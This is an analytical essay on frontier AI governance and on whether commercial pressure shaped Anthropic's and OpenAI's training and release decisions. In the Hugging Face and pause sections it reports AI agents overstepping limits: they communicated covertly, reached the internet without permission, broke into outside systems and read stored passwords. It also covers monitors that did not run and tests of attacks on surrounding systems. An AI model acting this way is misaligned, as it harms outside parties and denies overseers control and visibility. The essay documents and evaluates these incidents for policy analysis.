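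Bengio doubts that such rules will arrive in time. In October 2026 he published an open letter in Transformer, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, asking researchers to quit. He rejects both the argument that America must reach self-improving AI before China and each company's claim that only it can be trusted to get there first. He writes that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship.

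Bengio concedes that people inside the companies have information and resources that outsiders lack. If only the most worried staff leave, their departure may make the companies less careful without slowing them much. Bengio could also use these people at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded that is trying to build safer AI and needs researchers. His letter makes more sense as a plan to staff an alternative to the companies than as a way to stop the race.

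### What Anthropic asks of everyone and does alone

Anthropic now says that voluntary restraint is not enough. In November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law and listed steps the company had already taken towards them.

| Principle | What Amodei wants in law | What Anthropic does without a law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Reports before training and internal use as well as before release | Publishes risk reports |
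| Testing and auditing | Government or licensed testers, with power to block a model | Uses outside testers, who cannot block a model |
| Embedded evaluators | Access like an employee's at every frontier developer | Has let in METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successor | 14 days, with safety work exempt |
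| Pacing | Safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further | Delayed its next main training run by at least six weeks, to January |

Amodei compares the speed limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait gives people time to study each new model before that model speeds up work on the next. Anthropic's own wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one it wants for the whole industry. This roughly matches the game's prediction, since a company that waits alone bears the whole burden.

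Anthropic will not stop altogether either. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks powerful AI can be built safely. He says the company would stop if it no longer believed that. Smaller research projects have continued during the training delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

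Outsiders can't check Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. It accepts that the delay is probably real, because Anthropic also mentioned it in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

Other critics think the proposed law is too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says it would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. AI Futures Project researchers Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield argue that regulators can't judge models case by case because nobody knows how to measure a model's future dangers reliably. A regulator's approval might then benefit the company more than the public. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have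 proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause on advanced AI development until federal rules are in place.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, largely agrees with Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. He says the only federal bill the company's lobbyists have backed was an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that most state laws may exceed. Anthropic could answer Bullock by spending money and political capital on a bill that gives the government real power to block models.

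### Where to set the limit

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what measure a common rule should use. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's five principles, Altman and Brockman propose limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits would rise as safety methods improve. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing them partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training and is lower for better models.

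In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with his company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it ignores the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and act on its own. He compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives the figures.

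| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Companies could also game such a limit by shifting effort to reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a waiting period before the model helps build its successor.

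The companies differ more over enforcement. OpenAI's plan relies on agreement among developers, and Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that it doesn't settle who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. OpenAI argues that a developer slowing down alone can't know whether others are doing the same, and says its own pause in training in September hurt its competitive position. An agreement without penalties might work if executives care enough about the danger to wait whenever their rivals do, but someone would still have to check that they were all waiting. If any of them cares more about profit, the agreement also needs a penalty.

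### What state laws require

Three American states have passed laws aimed at frontier AI developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers the audits.

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
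| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

None of these duties lets an official stop a release because the model is dangerous. The bill New York's legislature first passed in 2025 forbade developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed the ban.

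The laws can still discourage some releases. California can penalise a company for breaking a promise in its published framework not to release a model above a certain level of risk. But the company writes the framework and may change it if it publishes its reasons. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic kept its existing policy and wrote a separate framework to satisfy SB 53, so a developer can promise the state less than it promises the public.

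The fines are also small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter sales. In the two-company game, the expected penalty had to exceed $2 billion to change either company's choice.

These rules may not cover some of the most capable models. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anthropic used less than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said a threshold based only on computation had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. The company now recommends a threshold of 10^25 operations, which McCandlish expects would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

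### The suit to halt development

A court could in principle do what these laws don't. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders about the danger to humanity.

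An order against all five would largely solve the dilemma among them, because none would gain customers from another's restraint. But the suit faces serious obstacles. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must show that they personally lost money or property, which is hard to do for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. A judge would also have to decide which models are too advanced and when work on them could resume, with little guidance from the law. The state's own lawsuit against OpenAI avoids the first problem, because the attorney general doesn't have to show such a loss, but it names only one developer.

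### Evaluators inside the companies

Any rule about training or internal use depends on someone who can see inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff had received employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

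The comparison with banks overstates the outside oversight that both companies face. A bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change what it does, whereas METR can only report what it finds. Mowshowitz also thinks the companies give less access than they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect.

An earlier METR review at Anthropic found that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety framework, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The company had told investors only that it might soon reach such a threshold. METR also said that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

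According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but a government inspector could read the details without publishing them.

On-site evaluators could make a common rule much more effective by helping regulators catch violations. If the fine for an early release were $4 billion and regulators caught 30% of violations, the expected penalty would be $1.2 billion, and both companies would still release early. If evaluators raised the detection rate to 70%, the expected penalty would be $2.8 billion, and both would wait.

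### Private regulators and legal incentives

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes a system between self-regulation and direct government control. The government would authorise private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that opt in. In return, certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. Specialised private bodies might hire better experts and update their standards faster than a legislature can.

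In the game, a reward for waiting has the same effect as a penalty for releasing. If the legal protection is worth more than $2 billion to a company and the standards require it to wait, it will wait. But a developer that cares more about speed than the protection can refuse to join. The certifying bodies might also compete for developers by lowering their standards, so the government would have to watch them closely.

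The protection reduces the threat of lawsuits, which is one of the things that make companies careful. Amodei argues the opposite, that obeying AI regulation should not shield a company that fails to take reasonable care. Ball's proposal covers only customers' misuse, so it makes more sense for a crime that a stranger commits with a chatbot than for a developer that loses control of its own agents.

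### Whether rules would entrench the leaders

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video start-up Argil, objects that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also asks who would oversee officials with the power to switch off a company's models. Karpf, who wants outside regulation, points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his own company was ahead in the AI race.

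Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the companies didn't invent the danger to sell regulation. Their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and many researchers with no stake in an AI company agree. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers that he cites, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Bengio says a slowdown would cost the leading companies money, according to Vesti.bg's *Идва ли COVID моментът за AI?*.

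This answers the charge of bad faith well, but sincere people can still favour rules that suit them. Toner and McCauley themselves warned in 2024 that regulation could protect early leaders from competition. New York exempts developers with $500 million or less in annual revenue from its main duties, which should protect most start-ups, though Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute how much such exemptions spare them. As long as the leaders don't write the rules, rules that apply only to the largest developers seem more likely to slow the leaders than to entrench them.

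### Rivals abroad

An American law can bind every American developer but not Chinese developers. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026 because he didn't want the United States to lose its lead. Amodei says that lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If American developers had to wait a full 90 days with each new generation of models and Chinese developers never slowed down, a six-month lead would be gone after two generations. With 60-day waits, a twelve-month lead would be gone after six generations.

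That is close to the worst case, because other work would continue during the wait and Chinese developers may depend partly on copying American models. Amodei wants to protect the American lead with tighter controls on chip exports and better defences against theft, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. These measures would allow a moderate slowdown without losing the lead, but probably not a long one.

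A long slowdown would require the two governments to restrain each other, and no higher authority can penalize either one. Bengio recalls that in 1946 the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control, and that the plan failed because neither side would leave the race first. An agreement would have the best chance if both governments feared superhuman AI more than they wanted to win, and if each could check what the other was training. So far they have set up a hotline for reporting incidents.

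### Resilience instead of control

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that society's fate depends so heavily on how fast a few companies develop AI. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, and they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they argue that people and organisations will determine how fast AI's effects arrive, because they must change how they work before they can use it well. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They therefore urge reform of institutions and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's dangers.

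Better-protected computer systems, for example, reduce the damage from an attack whichever developer's model carries it out. In the first section's release decision, resilience lowers H, the loss to everyone else. If it cut H from $100 trillion to $10 trillion, society would gain from a release whenever the added probability of catastrophe was below about 0.036%, up from 0.004%. The company's threshold would stay at 0.2%, so the company's and society's interests would still conflict on some releases, but far fewer. Resilience would also help against Chinese models and others that no American law covers.

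The argument about slow institutions applies best to AI that people choose to adopt. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need anyone there to change their working habits. Resilience also takes time to build, and nobody knows how to protect people fully against an engineered pandemic or a system that humans can no longer control. Kapoor and colleagues are probably right that society has neglected resilience, but a country can strengthen its hospitals and computer networks while also limiting what developers may train.

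## Does commercial pressure change decisions to train and release models?

How much society needs outside rules depends partly on how AI companies behave without them. A company has earned some confidence if it repeatedly gives up large sums when a model looks dangerous, but not if it weakens its safeguards whenever they become expensive, however well designed its board or governing trust seems.

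The best evidence that a company resisted commercial pressure would be a delay that seriously hurt its business and that it had no commercial reason to accept. It would appear to have yielded if it loosened a rule just as the rule began to constrain it, or if managers overruled a warning to protect a launch. Recent events at OpenAI and Anthropic resemble each of these, but nearly all have more than one plausible explanation.

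### Why outsiders seldom see the reasons

Delaying a model is good evidence that a company puts safety before profit only if a company that cared solely about money would probably not have done it. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to put safety or profit first when the two conflict, and the company then delays a model after an embarrassing accident. A safety-first company would do this 90% of the time, but a profit-first company might do it 60% of the time because its customers are nervous. The observer should then raise the probability that the company puts safety first from 50% to only 60%. If the company instead accepts a long delay that wins it no goodwill, which a safety-first company would do 60% of the time and a profit-first company 10% of the time, the probability rises to 86%.

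Outsiders rarely know enough to choose such figures. They don't see planned release dates, so they usually learn of a delay only when the company announces it. A company has good reasons to announce a delay, but no good reason to disclose that a manager overruled a tester. Overruled warnings become public through leaks, lawsuits and departing staff, who may have grievances.

Public calls for caution are weaker evidence of restraint than delays. In June 2026, Anthropic urged the leading laboratories to slow down or pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had confidentially filed for a public offering days earlier.

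Safety frameworks are company policies that link a model's measured capabilities to required safeguards or to a halt. They could make a company's decisions easier to judge by fixing in advance what it will do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A policy that combined the best practice on each criterion from all twelve would have scored 54%.

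The scores measure written promises, so a careful company with a vague policy would get a low score. But Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision. Outsiders then can't tell whether a company has kept its promise, let alone why it acted.

### Holding back Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, only to selected organisations. They used it to secure their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to other customers. Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

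Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was $11.56 billion. If a general release in April would have raised sales by 10%, waiting two months cost the company roughly $770 million in revenue.

The danger was at least partly real. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

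Anthropic also had commercial reasons to wait. If criminals had used Mythos in a major attack, the company would have faced lawsuits and probably harsher laws. The organisations it invited were the kind of customers it wants, and withholding a model as too dangerous to sell is good advertising for the next one. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve a large new model to everyone, since it rented $5 billion worth at short notice later that year.

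These facts don't show that the danger was a pretext, and Anthropic's trustees reportedly supported the restriction. But a company that cared only about profit might have done much the same. The delay also ended once Anthropic had safeguards that let it sell most of the model's capabilities, and it is hard to guess how long it would have waited without them.

### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack

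In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, the models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for two months. The dates come from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and the audit by Not For Private Gain.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI team notices that agents meant to work separately are communicating, and that some have reached the internet without permission |
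| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to the agents but decide that the test need not stop |
| 4 July | The agents crash an internal server |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

On-call staff made the decision of 27 June, apparently without understanding what the agents were doing. The team that had noticed the agents in May seems not to have told the right people, so the on-call staff probably didn't knowingly overrule a warning. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, later wrote that, as of 6 July, he and his colleagues still didn't know about the agents' hidden communication. In its technical report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. No public evidence shows that an executive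 weighed the danger against a launch date and chose to launch.

Commercial pressure may have mattered earlier, when OpenAI decided what to monitor. It had AI systems that read other models' reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but Not For Private Gain notes that they did not run on these tests. OpenAI has since estimated that its expanded monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, which would give a company short of computing power an obvious reason to monitor less. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says instead that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, though both explanations could be true.

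The office of California's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times, saying OpenAI knew that the models were dangerous and the test environment was flawed. The attorney general's lawsuit may eventually force OpenAI to disclose internal messages that show what managers knew and what they feared they would lose by delaying.

After the attack, OpenAI said its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the company's review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). If the committee heard nothing before July, it had no chance to use its power to halt work.

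### OpenAI's pauses before Astra

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped all work in its research clusters in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, and it restarted each project only after checking it. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and delayed its largest planned training run for longer.

A second reason for caution emerged on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Astra was a forthcoming model that had played no part in the attack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines that level as the ability either to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or to carry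 out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. OpenAI paused all work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.

Under the framework, OpenAI had promised to pause development at that level. It had never before paused any development for safety reasons, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and declared its new safeguards sufficient. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra within days.

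OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. The delay to Astra's release is also hard to measure, because Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) found the original timing unclear. If OpenAI lost a month, and Astra would have added 10% to sales, the delay would have cost about $330 million at OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. The extra monitoring continues to cost money after the release.

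OpenAI could show some improvement for the money. It built tests that gave a model a chance to attack surrounding systems instead of solving its task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. In another set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden hacking requests, up from 59%. OpenAI reported these results itself and credits them partly to research that began long before the summer.

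The pauses made commercial sense. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states had told it to keep its documents. A second attack would have alarmed customers and investors as OpenAI prepared to go public. OpenAI was also protecting itself, since Axios reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into the company's own systems and read 956 stored passwords and other secrets.

The pause on Astra is better evidence than the rest, because OpenAI had written the rule years earlier and applied it to a model that had not attacked anyone. But OpenAI had also promised to update the framework before any model became Critical, which would have meant deciding in advance which safeguards such a model needed. Not For Private Gain points out that it hadn't done so. OpenAI therefore wrote the conditions for restarting after it had stopped, and judged for itself that it had met them. The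 rule probably caused the pause, but it had little effect on how long the pause lasted.

### Pauses at Anthropic

Anthropic, by contrast, publicly insisted that August that it didn't need to slow down because its safety measures were solid enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 1 September it disclosed that it had paused some work after its own models broke into outside systems during tests.

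Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on those models. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, while product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old work. Even at $1 million a year each, 150 engineers cost only about $12.5 million a month, so the company's main loss was the features it didn't build.

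Anthropic could have gained some credit by announcing these pauses in August, when OpenAI announced its own, but it waited until September. That counts slightly against the idea that companies slow down for show. It also means that outsiders can fail to notice when a company holds back, as well as when commercial pressure affects its decisions.

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, in addition to postponing its next main training run to January. He wrote of "costly delays" but described the six-week delay as a precaution rather than a response to any particular danger, Scripps News reports.

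This announcement is more informative than the restriction of Mythos, because a newly listed company has strong reasons to look like it is moving fast and no recent scandal forced Anthropic to act. Investors bought the shares even though the prospectus had mentioned the training delay. But the public offering had just added to Anthropic's already large reserves, so it could afford a short delay more easily than ever before.

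### Two early promises at OpenAI

There is earlier evidence of companies yielding to commercial pressure, starting with OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to give its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, spread over four years. Because the amount was fixed, it became a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company grew. If that computing power tripled every year, the promised amount would have been less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two.

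In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the safety team, that the team had never received the promised computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI had set no schedule and still had three years to deliver, but it was already dissolving the team. Computing power that a safety team doesn't get goes to training or to customers, so this is fairly good evidence that commercial needs came first.

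OpenAI launched GPT-4o in the same month. According to The Verge, a company representative admitted anonymously that OpenAI had squeezed the safety review into one week, and called this "just not the best way to do it". Spokesperson Lindsey Held said the launch "didn't cut corners" on safety. A week may have been enough for a model with GPT-4o's modest abilities. But the anonymous account suggests that the launch date determined the length of the review, as people who worry about commercial pressure would expect.

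### Anthropic's promise to halt

Anthropic made the clearest change to a rule. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to stop training and releasing stronger models if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise.

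Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what all developers do. The company argues that if it paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't.

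Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. The science of testing had turned out to be too weak to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. The federal government had done little. And one company alone might be unable to put in place some of the safeguards planned for the highest levels, such as security that could stop the most capable states from stealing a model. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined those safeguards to make them easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

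Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. The same article reports that the board unanimously approved the change to the pledge. Anthropic was fighting with the Pentagon over limits on military use that same week, but a source told reporters that the timing was unrelated, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

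Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, listed in an appendix to the policy. These circumstances involve "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, and clearly no rival will soon | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
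| Every rival with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| One rival adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A careless rival is close behind | No promise to delay |

The last row, which matters most, is missing from the appendix. It describes the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, which is probably the most likely situation when the leading developers are only months apart. A delay would cost a commercial company the most in that situation.

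When Anthropic loosened the rule, it was not yet stopping the company from doing anything, but it was about to become more demanding. Anthropic says in the new policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". But two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the next threshold for AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk that its models pursue aims of their own. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only the higher one.

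An earlier, smaller example dates from May 2025, when Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3, its third level of safeguards. That month it amended a footnote so that its security standard for that level no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the change minor, and it may have been, but it narrowed the requirement just as the company first had to meet it.

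Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, first reacted badly to the rewrite because the old promise had made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards. They came to see the change more favourably, particularly because Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals and regular reports on the overall risk of its models. Losing the promise also worried them less than it worried some critics, partly because a footnote had always let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival neglected its own. They also report Anthropic's argument that a company has an incentive not to admit crossing a threshold if it must halt when it does. They prefer an honest statement to a promise the company would break.

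Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the policy's rewrite, defends it in a personal post. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* similarly stresses that the company could always revise its policy, but concedes that readers could easily get the impression that it had bound itself. That impression helped Anthropic with recruits and the public for more than two years, so the company can hardly blame the misunderstanding entirely on them.

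Williams and Freund also argue that Anthropic could have kept more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. Such a promise would not let a careless rival take the lead, so the collective action problem Anthropic cites doesn't explain why it left the promise out.

The new policy does add some checks. If one of Anthropic's risk reports relies heavily on the argument that rival companies are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it. An update in April 2026 let the trustees request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

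Anthropic's behaviour since then has in one respect been stricter than its policy. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of the policy removed all references to cyber operations, yet two months later the company held back Mythos because of its hacking ability. The weaker policy has made Anthropic's decisions harder to predict, because they now depend more on what executives think at the time, but it has not obviously made them less strict.

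Competition changed this rule, as Anthropic itself says. It is less clear that the desire for revenue did, since a lab funded entirely by donations might also refuse to fall behind reckless rivals. But Anthropic can stay at the frontier only by selling models, so wanting to keep up and wanting revenue almost always lead to the same decision.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

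A clause like this is reasonable for one company acting alone, because withholding a dangerous ability does less good if it is already on sale elsewhere. But Stelling and colleagues warn that when several companies measure risk against one another, they can all weaken their standards together. If each company may lower its standards to slightly above those of its weakest rival, one careless release lowers the standard for everybody without any company breaking its promise.

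In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. The older framework remains in force, but California can penalise OpenAI only for breaking the newer one. Not For Private Gain compared the two frameworks.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legally enforceable) |
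|---|---|---|
| Critical capability | Stop further development | No such promise |
| Outside testers | Work with them on evaluations and safeguards | "May" seek their input |
| Internal safety advisers | Decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards suffice | No such role |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Mostly not covered |

On this comparison, the promise that led OpenAI to pause work on Astra in August appears only in the voluntary document, so OpenAI could have continued without breaking the framework that California enforces. The pause shows that a voluntary promise can affect a company's decisions, but the new framework suggests that OpenAI would rather not be legally bound by this one.

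OpenAI promised the state less than it had promised the public. This need not mean that it plans to abandon the older framework, since lawyers normally promise as little as possible where a breach brings penalties, and Anthropic also keeps a separate document for regulators. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so OpenAI would have risked very little money by making all the same promises to the state.

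### Dismissals, resignations and fears

Employees see more than outsiders do, and several have suffered for saying what they think. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information.

The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to its evaluators was part of his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

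Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what permission they had. Both could be partly right if the researchers broke a rule to report a real concern. The following month OpenAI gave METR formal access to its work, so it evidently didn't want to exclude METR. But under a formal agreement the company controls the scope and can remove confidential details, which it can't do when researchers speak freely.

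Others resigned. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

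These departures deserve some weight, because leaving usually means giving up a large salary and future shares. But they are a biased sample, since people who think the company is behaving well have no reason to resign in public, and some who disagree stay quiet to keep their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and has stayed, puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considers current models low-risk.

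OpenAI has also split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved its biology and hacking specialists into the teams that build the systems. The case for doing so, given in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, is that colleagues can end up filing warnings with a central team and forgetting them. The missed signals of May and June make this a serious argument, but specialists who report to the head of a product may also find it harder to delay that product.

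Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026) that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. These models are reportedly far more powerful than the companies' public ones and have been hard to control in tests. Some staff think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back.

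If the report is right, both companies are already forgoing revenue by not selling their best models. But they can still use those models to write code and speed up research, and some staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, though Anthropic says that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Internal use also helps a company build its next model, which may offset some of the revenue it loses by delaying a release. Commercial pressure could then lead to more internal use, which OpenAI's legally enforceable framework mostly doesn't cover.

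### Short delays and open-ended halts

Anthropic and OpenAI have both accepted delays of a few weeks or months. By the rough estimates above, holding back Mythos cost Anthropic about 7% of a quarter's revenue, and delaying Astra cost OpenAI about 3%. These were real sacrifices, but neither threatened the company's position. The two formal delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested may have cost even less.

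An open-ended halt would be much more expensive, because customers switch to better models and the company must still pay for its computing contracts. Anthropic removed its promise of such a halt before the promise could take effect. OpenAI kept its promise for Astra but ended the pause within a month, under conditions it wrote during the pause.

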